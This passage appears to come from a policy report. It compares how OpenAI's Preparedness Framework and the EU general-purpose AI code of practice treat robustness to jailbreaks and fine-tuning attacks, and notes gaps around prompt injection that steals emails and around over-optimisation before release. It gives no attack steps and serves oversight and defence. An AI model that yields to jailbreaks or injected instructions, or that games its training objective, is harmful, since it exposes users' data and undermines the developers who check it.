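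OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework treats resistance to jailbreaks as one of several possible safeguards, alongside monitoring and restricting access to trusted users. Evidence of this resistance can include expert testing and the results of public competitions. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to make safety measures for the most advanced models sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks.

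None of the three sets a maximum attack success rate, which is understandable because the rate depends so much on the attacker, the judge and the number of attempts. The company or a regulator therefore has to judge what counts as "highly unlikely" or "sufficiently robust". The requirements also fit the other two routes less well. A prompt injection that steals one person's emails does far less harm than the companies' frameworks address. Over-optimisation happens before release, and a test of whether outsiders can jailbreak the finished model is not designed to detect it.
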